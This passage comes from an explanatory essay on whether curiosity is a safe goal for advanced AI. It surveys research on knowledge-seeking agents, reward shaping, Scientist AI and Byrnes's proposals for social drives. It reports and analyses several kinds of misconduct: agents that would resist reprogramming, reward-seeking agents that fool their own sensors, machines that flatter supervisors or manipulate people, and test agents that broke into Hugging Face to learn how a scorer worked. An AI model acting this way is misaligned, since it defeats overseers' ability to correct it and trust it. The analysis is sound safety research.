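|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | more than 30 |
| 1 | 5 | more than 35 |
| 2 | 2.5 | more than 37.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | more than 39.7 |

A machine that plans ahead can expect to reach the later rows, so the penalty has to be at least 40 from the start. Its curiosity about the town protects the town slightly at first but hardly at all after a few years.

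A fixed penalty may also become too small as the machine becomes more capable and can think of experiments worth more to it. A penalty of 50 prevents the experiment worth 40, but not one worth 100.

Uncertainty weakens the penalty too. Suppose the experiment always yields 40 units but has only a 10% chance of destroying the town. A penalty of 50 lowers the experiment's expected value by 5, to 35, so the machine still goes ahead. The penalty would have to be more than 300 to make it choose watching instead. If designers forbade harm whatever the gain, a machine that obeyed strictly could do almost nothing, because almost every action has some tiny chance of hurting somebody. They would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

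Designers would also have to define harm. If the penalty counts only deaths, the machine can keep everyone alive in tanks. If it relies on reports from the town, the machine can prevent or falsify them. To solve these problems, designers would have to teach the machine what is bad for people and how much it matters, which is the work Musk hoped to avoid by proposing curiosity.

### Getting the intended kind of curiosity

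Alexander has a second objection, which would apply even if the right kind of curiosity were safe. Designers can't simply write a goal into a modern AI. They reward some actions and punish others, and many different goals can fit the same pattern of rewards. Suppose they reward an AI whenever it seems curious. It finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and it passes every test. It could still want any of these:

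- To know where every atom in the solar system is. It could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since there would be nothing left to be uncertain about.
- To learn about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, who would only give it more to keep track of.
- To observe whatever is most complex by some mathematical measure. Random noise is more complex than people by some measures, so it might replace us with noise.

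Mowshowitz makes a point similar to the first of these about Musk's own example, an AI that wants to know where humanity will go. Such an AI could most easily answer its question by making sure humanity goes nowhere.

A careful formula can rule out some of these cases. For instance, a formula that rewards learning how the world works wouldn't reward the machine for emptying the solar system, because it would learn nothing about the laws of nature from an empty one. But the formula helps only if training produces a machine that actually pursues it. Alexander notes that every AI company has this problem. He thinks it is worse for xAI because companies can practise getting machines to follow orders with today's office assistants, whereas a maximally curious office assistant has no obvious use. People could also order an obedient machine to be curious and later tell it to stop, but they would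 have no such control over a machine whose only goal was curiosity.

Alexander sees little evidence that the Waluigi effect happens. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and he has never seen it flip to praising him. If the effect were real, it would also threaten Musk's plan, because a curious AI could flip into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

Musk proposed addressing the training problem with tools that look inside an AI and trace a mistake or a deception back to its origin. He also said that an AI has to seek the truth to do physics, since a rocket built on false beliefs will blow up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about the physics and still lie to us about what it had done. He added that Soviet and Nazi scientists made real discoveries. Musk said that people stuck in such a system will do physics and needn't believe in the system. This supports Patel's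 point more than Musk's, because it means that someone can do careful physics without controlling, or caring about, how it is used.

### Agents that want only knowledge

Mathematicians have studied pure curiosity in idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build such agents, but mathematicians can work out what they would do. The best known, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every world that a computer program could generate, treats simpler worlds as more likely, and chooses whatever brings the most expected reward. Somebody has to supply that reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed a knowledge-seeking agent that doesn't need one. Its only aim is to explore its world completely. Each observation rules out the worlds that would have produced a different one, and the agent acts to rule out as much as it can.

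Later versions differ in what they count as knowledge. Aslanides describes several in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates these agents. An entropy-seeking agent values surprise, so it could go on throwing a fair die forever, which is another case of the noisy-TV problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives this kind of distraction as the reason such an agent does badly in worlds with real randomness. An information-seeking agent values only changes in its beliefs about which world it is in, so a die that it knows to be fair never distracts it.

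*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proved that the information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information. The agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. That could sometimes protect the town, because an agent that could already predict the destructive experiment's result would learn nothing by running it. But the town is in danger when the agent can't yet predict the result, because the experiment is worth 40 units only in that case.

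The same agent avoids actions that lead to traps it can never leave. This apparent caution protects only the agent's own ability to learn, since a trap would deprive it of all the information it could have gained later. A ruined town isn't a trap for the agent unless it needed something there, such as the power station. The proofs therefore address Alexander's worry about noise but not his worry about fruit flies.

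### Whether a curious agent would deceive itself

A knowledge-seeking agent has one advantage over most others. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device that can change the agent's observations before they reach it. For the household robot, this could be a program that edits the camera's pictures and the record of deliveries. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would keep using the box.

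An agent that wants reward would set the box to report the highest possible reward, which is 1. Let q be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects to earn honestly if it does have one. Using the box is worth at least q. Acting honestly is worth at most q r̄ + (1 − q), even if everything goes perfectly in worlds without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

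q > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns half the maximum by honest work will start cheating by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, while one that earns 90% may not start until it is 91% sure.

An agent with a goal would make the box show that the goal had been reached. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would make the box show something predictable, and so would stop observing the world. A knowledge-seeking agent would learn more from the real world than from the box, because it already knows what its own program will make the box display. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine.

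They call most of their results "arguments", not theorems. The one about the knowledge-seeking agent is for an ideal version that already knows its world, and it shows only that this version won't use the box constantly. They also model the world as a program with no randomness. If the box could produce real noise, an agent that valued surprise might find it as attractive as the die.

An agent that does not deceive itself brings both benefits and risks for people nearby. A knowledge-seeking agent stays interested in the outside world and keeps acting on it, while an agent occupied with a false score may do little else.

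Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's program, which introduces something like death. The reward-seeking agent now behaves as if its only goal were survival, because it can collect its false rewards for as long as nobody changes it. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't go that far, since survival alone teaches it nothing. But it can't choose good experiments if its program is replaced with a simpler one, so it still tries to prevent changes. If its designers saw it preparing to destroy a town and tried to reprogram it, it would have a reason to stop them.

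### Exploring everything

Curiosity can also be dangerous to the curious. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that pursue reward and explore enough to end up behaving as well as possible in any world a computer could simulate. In symbols, the agent must satisfy

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

where h is everything that has happened to it so far, V* is the most reward any behaviour could earn from then on, and V^π is what its own behaviour will earn. The gap must shrink to zero with probability 1 as time passes. This is a weaker demand than it sounds, because the agent only has to do as well as it can from wherever it ends up. A robot lying broken at the foot of the stairs meets the definition, since nothing it could do would earn it more.

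Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to get itself destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can never again reach a dangerous situation, such as a robot locked in a padded room, has lost most of its freedom to act. The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever.

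The reason is that the agent can never stop trying things. Suppose the robot has thrown itself down the stairs ten times, survived, and gained nothing. In some possible world consistent with everything it has seen, the eleventh fall brings perfect reward forever. If the robot gives up after ten falls, it will behave badly in that world, which the definition doesn't allow. The same reasoning applies after any number of falls. If each fall has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 100 falls is 37%, and of surviving 500 is under 1%.

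One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't expect it to work and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem covers any event that the agent keeps having a recognisable chance to cause, not only its own destruction. If the agent can destroy the town, it will eventually do so unless it first loses the ability.

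This result concerns agents that must eventually do well in every possible world, but designers don't have to build such agents. The Bayes-optimal agent described earlier doesn't have to meet that requirement. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 at every step after that, but there is a 50% chance that the moment never comes. Rewards are discounted by 10% per step. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the moment will never come. Another trial would then be worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries the second action again.

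An agent that gives up exploring may be wrong to do so, but it stays out of danger. For the same reason, a curiosity drive that fades with experience is less dangerous than a guarantee that the agent will try everything. Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent avoids traps, though it presumably needs some reason to suspect a trap.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of explorer, called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, who could be a person, choose the action. The higher its estimate of how much it would learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, and it hands over control less and less. In a simple simulated world with dangers whose effects it couldn't undo, it did better than its mentor and better than agents that explored for themselves.

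In the town example, Mentee's curiosity would determine when it asks its human mentor what to do. This arrangement is only as safe as the mentor's decisions. Mentee could also pursue reward on its own the rest of the time, so designers would still need to choose that reward carefully.

### Larger experiments

An agent driven only by curiosity may destroy a town it has no interest in. Alexander imagines that a curious superintelligence would eventually lose interest in intelligent life and take the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator. He is partly joking, but the reasoning is sound, because bigger experiments need more energy and material, and analysing the results needs more computers. An agent that can always learn a little more by expanding has no natural stopping point.

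Musk's remark about solar cells is the best reply. Humanity uses a tiny part of the matter and energy in the solar system, so a machine would gain very little by taking our share and would lose a unique source of information. Whether this protects us depends on how much the machine can learn elsewhere. Suppose it expects to learn a million units from the rest of the solar system, and the town's land and materials would increase its capacity by one part in ten thousand. If what it learns grows in proportion to its capacity, it gains 100 units by taking them and loses the 10 it would have learned by watching the town.

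The town does better if extra capacity soon stops helping the machine. The next telescope might add almost nothing to the thousand it already has, in which case Musk's argument would work. It would work best for a machine already spread across the solar system. For a machine just starting out on Earth, most of the power stations, factories and metal within reach would belong to people.

### Information as a means

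Removing the curiosity drive would not remove the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. On that reading, they wanted information as a means to an end. An agent that calculates what information is worth will take it whenever it expects to gain more than it loses, and harm to outsiders counts as a loss only if the agent's goal includes it. Unlike a curious agent, though, it would stop when more information couldn't improve its score.

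### A scientist that doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would separate understanding the world from acting in it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. One part produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty. The system has no goals in the world, and its designers don't train it to imitate or please people.

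Such a system could estimate what the destructive experiment would reveal and how many people it would kill, but it would have no reason to run it. Bengio and his colleagues also want Scientist AI to check other machines by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. The action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. The penalty for harm needed this kind of estimate, which would now come from a system that gains nothing by getting it wrong.

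People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. They could also misuse Scientist AI's answers, or connect it to a program that acts on them. It would probably learn more slowly than an agent that ran its own experiments, because existing data often fit several theories equally well. Scientist AI could identify which experiment would distinguish between the theories, but someone else would have to run it.

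## Whether built-in drives serve the designer's aims

Scientist AI avoids trouble by not acting, but a household robot has to act, and its designers may want to give it drives that help it learn. The robot will pursue whatever they reward, not their reason for rewarding it. If they reward it for opening new drawers only so that it finds the mugs sooner, it will seek out new drawers as well as mugs.

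Human evolution produced the same mismatch. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors get enough energy, and sexual desire led to children. People now consume sugary drinks that make them ill, and they use contraception to have sex without having children. Most of them know why these drives evolved, but knowing this makes little difference to what they want.

### Why designers might add drives anyway

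An obvious remedy is to reward only what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this can give worse results even by the designer's own measure. They separate that measure, which they call fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. The best reward function is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens in the agent's life when it learns from r, F(h) is the designer's score for that life, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The designer's own measure is one of the candidates for r. The best candidate therefore never scores lower than the designer's measure, and it may score higher.

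*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives the hungry-thirsty example, in which an agent lives on a grid with food in one place and water in another. The designer cares only about hunger, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty.

A perfect planner would need no reward for drinking, because it would work out that it must drink before it can eat. A learner has to discover this. Suppose the food is three steps from the water and the agent learns with the household robot's simple rule. Each successful trip passes value back by one situation, so the agent needs four trips before it gives any value to being at the water with its thirst quenched. If relief from thirst is itself rewarded, the agent learns to drink from its first drink.

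The size of that reward matters. Suppose each drink prevents thirst for six steps. A round trip then takes ten steps: one to drink, three to reach the food, three to eat three meals, and three to walk back thirsty. The agent gets 1 point for each meal and w points for each step without thirst.

| w | Reward for a round trip | Reward for ten steps at the water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 1 |
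| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

If w is above 0.75, the agent does best by staying at the water and never eating. A weaker reward for relieving thirst speeds up its learning without changing the best plan.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in 2010 with a simulated animal and two boxes. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it on the step after opening the box. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and scored each by how often the animal ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function they found penalised hunger by 0.05 a step in most situations, but by only 0.01 when a box had just opened. The animal therefore spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, and had learned to reach and open them by the time the food arrived.

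With the best reward based only on meals, the animal tended to wait beside one box until it closed. The reward for opening boxes made it run back and forth between the two, which got it more food. Some other reward functions made it open boxes even more often, but then it didn't take the time to eat.

These results are good evidence that an extra drive can serve the designer's aim. But the researchers found the right drive by running the candidates through whole simulated lives and checking the outcome. A 2010 technical report co-written by Barto describes a more efficient search, which gradually improves a random reward function but still has to score the agent's behaviour. The makers of a household robot could do this in simulation, but nobody can release a superintelligence thousands of times to see which drives turn out well. The drive also suits only the environments in the test. If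 food disappeared from the boxes for good, the drive would still give the animal a reason to open them.

### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Designers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by choosing extra rewards that cancel out. The need for this was already clear in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal and got extra reward for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward on every lap.

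Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that doesn't have this fault. The designers give each situation a number, its potential, and reward the agent for moving to a situation with a higher one:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the potential of the situation the agent leaves, Φ(s′) is the potential of the one it reaches, and γ is the discount, the fraction of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay. This is called potential-based shaping.

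Suppose γ is 0.9, the hall has a potential of 0 and the kitchen has 0.5. The robot gets 0.45 for entering the kitchen and loses 0.5 for going back to the hall. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 0.45, and the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. Along any route the extra rewards cancel in the same way and leave only −Φ(start). This is the same for every plan, so the extra rewards don't change which plan is best.

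Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward, except a rescaling of the original, can make a worse plan look best unless the designers know more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward function that leaves the best plans unchanged.

A curiosity reward can take this form if the robot's record of opened drawers counts as part of its situation. If the potential is 0.1 for each drawer it has opened, the first drawer brings a reward of 0.09, and every later step deducts 0.01. With the discount, those deductions add up to exactly 0.09, so the reward encourages the robot to open the drawer now but the later deductions cancel it. The same method would stop the thirsty agent from settling beside the water.

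But the guarantee covers only the best plan, and a robot that is still learning may be following a much worse one. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these rewards affects learning in exactly the same way as giving the agent the potentials as its first estimates of value. Good first estimates save a lot of time, but to give the kitchen a high potential, the designers have to know that mugs are usually there.

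The method also preserves any mistake in the designers' original reward. If the robot could earn more points by hiding the mugs so that people kept asking for them, hiding them would still be its best plan after shaping.

### Whether a want outlives its reward

Another safeguard is to use an ordinary curiosity bonus and let it shrink to zero. A bonus based on visit counts shrinks by itself, but only for things the robot has seen before, so it would never run out in a house where new parcels arrive every day. A bonus that shrinks on a schedule reaches zero whatever the house contains.

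Once the bonus ends, the reward function contains only what the designers want. The agent may still seek new things, because it spent its early life learning to do so. In animals, learned rewards fade once the original reward stops, and simple learning programs behave similarly. Suppose the household robot values opening a drawer at 0.1 when the bonus ends, and each unrewarded opening halves the difference between that value and zero. After three such openings, the value is 0.0125.

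This correction happens because the robot tries the actions it values highly and learns when those values are wrong. Values that are too low are harder to correct. If the designers penalise the robot for touching the stove, then fit a heatproof gripper and remove the penalty, the robot will keep avoiding the stove and never learn that the penalty has gone. In a simple learner, then, a leftover liking for novelty should be easier to remove than a leftover fear.

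An agent also has to keep learning for its wants to fade. If its makers stop training it before they release it, it keeps the values it had when training stopped. A more capable agent that had come to value discovery for its own sake might foresee that further learning would weaken that value and try to prevent the change.

No experiment seems to settle how often this happens. Dai and colleagues got their best results by cutting their bonus during training, but they measured test scores, which don't show what a model seeks. Researchers could train agents with a curiosity bonus, remove it, and then use the test Amayuelas and colleagues suggest, a choice between two actions that differ only in how informative they are. A lasting preference for the more informative action would be evidence that the agents still wanted information after the reward for it was gone.

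Byrnes describes a related dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). Suppose designers label an AI's behaviour as honest or dishonest, and the AI learns to like one and dislike the other. If they keep labelling forever, the world will eventually change so much that the labels no longer match what they meant. For example, new technology might make some deceptions impossible for them to recognise. If they stop, the AI's understanding will keep changing, and what it learned to like as "honesty" may come to mean something else. Byrnes has no solution, and the dilemma applies to any drive whose object the agent has to learn to recognise.

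### The drives that designers are likely to leave out

Byrnes is at least as worried about the drives designers will omit as about the ones they add. In *Two subsystems*, he divides the possible drives into three categories.

| Category | Examples | What Byrnes expects in future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Perhaps curiosity, and attention to people and language | Present, because the AI wouldn't work without them |
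| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, pain, awe | Missing unless someone works out how to build them and persuades developers to do so |
| Drives no animal has | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Present, because they are easy to write and suit the developers' purposes |

He puts curiosity in the first row because of his start-up argument, and social drives in the second because people can be intelligent without the usual ones. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well. He says they understood the world, themselves, language and science, could carry out elaborate plans, and could answer questions about what was honourable, though honour didn't motivate them. People with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman who lacks an amygdala (a part of the brain involved in fear), also have general intelligence, and their social drives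 differ greatly.

Developers who want a capable machine therefore don't need to build in kindness. They also don't know how, because nobody has worked out how the brain produces it. Rewarding a rising bank balance, by contrast, takes a line or two of code. Byrnes thinks this reward would work well until the AI became clever enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

Steven Byrnes doesn't expect kindness to appear in an AI by itself. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he considers MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning with a model it has learned. If its reward were always 0, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. An AI with some other reward might behave well to win allies, but it would stop when it no longer needed them.

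The part about intelligence is convincing. The forecast about developers is less certain, because they have commercial reasons to make their machines pleasant. Language models have also learned much considerate behaviour from human text. Byrnes accepts that imitation may make language models easier to control, but he is writing about a machine that learns mainly from reward, as he thinks the brain does. Developers could reward such a machine for seeming kind, but they would then not know which goal they had instilled, which is the problem Alexander describes.

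### Sympathy and approval

In the July 2026 post, Byrnes considers how to supply the missing drives. He assumes that one group has already built a powerful brain-like AI that cares only about its reward, that other groups are about to do the same, and that attempts to halt the technology have failed. He asks what reward function the first group should use, and starts from two that he thinks people have.

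Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want others to like them, and later to live up to their self-image. Byrnes thinks people also have reversed versions of these drives for enemies, which make them enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights. He would leave the reversed versions out of an artificial mind.

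To build the sympathy and approval rewards, designers would need to find the machine's concepts of human feelings and connect them to its reward function. The machine might learn those concepts by watching videos of people. Videos could also prompt sympathy, but approval would require live conversation, because the people in videos aren't thinking about the machine.

A machine with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes expects a powerful one to strap everybody to tables and give them heroin, or to replace humanity with something that feels pleasure more efficiently. Approval Reward should counteract this, because people who want to be decent care about what others want as well as how they feel. A household robot that was proud of being considerate wouldn't drug its owner just to make him happy.

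Byrnes worries that the machine might feel sympathy for the wrong things. It might be as indifferent to us as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He thinks that in people, faces, voices and other cues trigger sympathy, and experience and self-interest then affect how far it extends.

He also considers whether decency depends on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody finding out. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would detect, so this thought wouldn't restrain it. If it wanted admiration badly enough, it might alter our brains to make us admire it more.

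Byrnes replies that the desire for approval also produces motives that don't depend on real observers. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon hero, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon hero into approving of them. He also notices that he dislikes being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, but hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest can survive a great difference in power, but only if the machine develops in the right way.

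The last danger is that a machine that wanted people to be happy and wanted to respect their customs might gradually change those customs until everyone accepted a life on drugs. Byrnes answers that a far-sighted machine could notice the pattern and object to it. He adds that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without taking over.

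The hungry-thirsty example gives some reason to doubt the last point. As the reward for avoiding thirst rises, the agent keeps making the same round trip until w reaches 0.75, and then it stops eating. We could calculate that limit because we knew the distances and how long a drink lasted. Nobody can calculate the limit for sympathy in a superintelligence, and it might move whenever the machine found a new way to make people happy. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what the right setting would be.

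### Pride in finding the truth

For approval to make a machine honest, designers need some influence over what the machine becomes proud of. Byrnes illustrates two ways pride can develop with the example of a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. His friends may admire people who know about wine, or he may love wine first, come to admire others who love it too, and then feel proud of being like them.

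Byrnes distrusts having a machine learn from people it admires. A machine that wants one supervisor's approval is rewarded whenever the supervisor expresses approval, whether the machine was honest or only appeared to be. Appearing honest is probably also easier to learn, because it immediately affects how the supervisor reacts, so the machine would likely learn to flatter.

He prefers to start with a built-in dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, an enthusiasm close to curiosity. He agrees that any capable agent will avoid confusion as a means to its goals, so he doesn't need this drive to make the machine investigate. He hopes that, combined with Approval Reward, it will grow into pride in being clear and truthful with other people. The designers would then be relying on a drive turning into something the machine values for itself, which they feared in the case of the drawers.

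His favourite plan is to give such a machine read-only access to books and websites, have it study how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and let it tell people what it thinks. He prefers this "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", as he calls it, to an obliging assistant, which would tell people what they wanted to hear. He also prefers it to a machine that acts on its own conclusions, which would do more damage if its values were wrong.

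Byrnes says that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse. People might ignore the machine's advice, especially if it recommended something drastic. The machine might also escape and take charge if it cared too much about the future, or not concentrate on what was important if it cared too little.

The evidence for the central step, from a love of understanding to pride in honesty, is also thin. It comes mostly from Byrnes's own temperament and that of people he knows, and he is still unsure how the step happens. Plenty of people enjoy solving problems and still lie. Bengio's Scientist AI would also answer questions truthfully, without needing to take pride in it. Byrnes's machine would have the advantage of choosing which questions to pursue and pressing people to listen, but the same abilities would make it dangerous if it took pride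 in the wrong thing.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, would let the agent choose its goals itself. The designers supply only a rule for choosing, which he calls a subjective function. Once the agent has chosen a goal, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The rule favours goals that will turn out better than the agent expects:

U = V − V̂

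Here V is the value the agent will actually get from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. Suppose the household robot expects 0.9 from fetching a mug and would get 0.9, expects 0.2 from pouring tea but would get 0.6, and expects 0 from opening a locked safe and would get 0. U is then 0 for the mug, 0.4 for the tea and 0 for the safe, so the robot pours tea until its estimate matches the value it gets.

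U is the discounted sum of the agent's reward prediction errors:

δ = R(s) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

This is the reward for reaching the goal plus potential-based shaping, with the agent's own estimates as the potential. The shaping therefore doesn't change the best plan for any one goal. The rule affects which goal the agent chooses and makes it lose interest once it has mastered that goal.

Gershman designed the rule to be hard to cheat. If an agent that could choose its own rewards decided that everything was wonderful, it would also expect everything to be wonderful, so nothing would exceed its expectations and U would be 0. He also connects the rule with people who choose arbitrary goals and pursue them very efficiently, such as the man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

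For the robot's owners, the drawback is that it loses interest in fetching mugs as soon as it is good at it. Gershman offers a version that takes some account of value as well:

αV + (1 − α)U

With α at 0.5, the mug scores 0.45 and the tea 0.5, so the robot practises pouring. With α at 0.8, the mug scores 0.72 and the tea 0.56, so it fetches the mug, but it does so because the mug is easy to fetch. V measures success at whatever goal the robot has set itself, and neither V nor U depends on what anybody asked for. Designers could restrict the robot to a list of permitted goals, though a long list would be hard to check, and shortening it would undermine the aim of letting the robot choose its own goals.

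The agent could also become stuck on a bad goal, as people do. Gershman thinks addiction may leave someone's ability to pursue goals intact but direct all of it towards getting the drug. An agent that was too optimistic might avoid information, because the truth could only disappoint it. It also isn't clear how an agent could know it was underestimating a goal and not correct the estimate at once. Gershman says the theory is not yet a practical algorithm.

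In *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), Csaky keeps the choice of ultimate aim with the designers. They give the agent a reward for learning progress and charge it for what it uses:

J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (r − λ_O C_O − λ_E C_E − λ_C C_C − λ_M C_M) ]

Here r is the learning progress at step t, and the four penalties are for observing, acting, computing and remembering. The designers set the weight λ on each penalty. The agent decides what to study, but the penalties limit how much it can study. If a robot made 5 units of progress by watching clouds but used electricity and computation that counted for 6 units, it would do better to stop.

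The prices also determine when the agent should expand. If a second camera adds 5 units of learning and costs 3, the agent should install it. Csaky predicts that such agents will keep improving their senses, their means of acting and their communication until the cost outweighs the benefit. He considers this a strength because he sees the AI as part of a larger system in which people and tools extend each other's abilities.

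However, the formula has no term for what the people in that system want. Csaky hypothesizes that an agent that learns more usually gains more useful control over its environment, though he expects exceptions. Even where he is right, the control is useful to the agent, not necessarily to those people. The formula also counts only costs to the agent, so an experiment that destroyed a town but used little electricity would have a low cost. Designers could add a fifth cost for harm to others, but they would have to define that harm and decide how much weight to give it, as they would for any other curious machine.

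Csaky warns that giving a machine humanlike limits doesn't make it safe. His paper is a research plan and reports no results, but it includes a way to test his prediction about costs. The prediction would be wrong if agents in simple grid worlds kept buying better sensors regardless of the price. That test would be worth running before anyone gives such an agent real money to spend.
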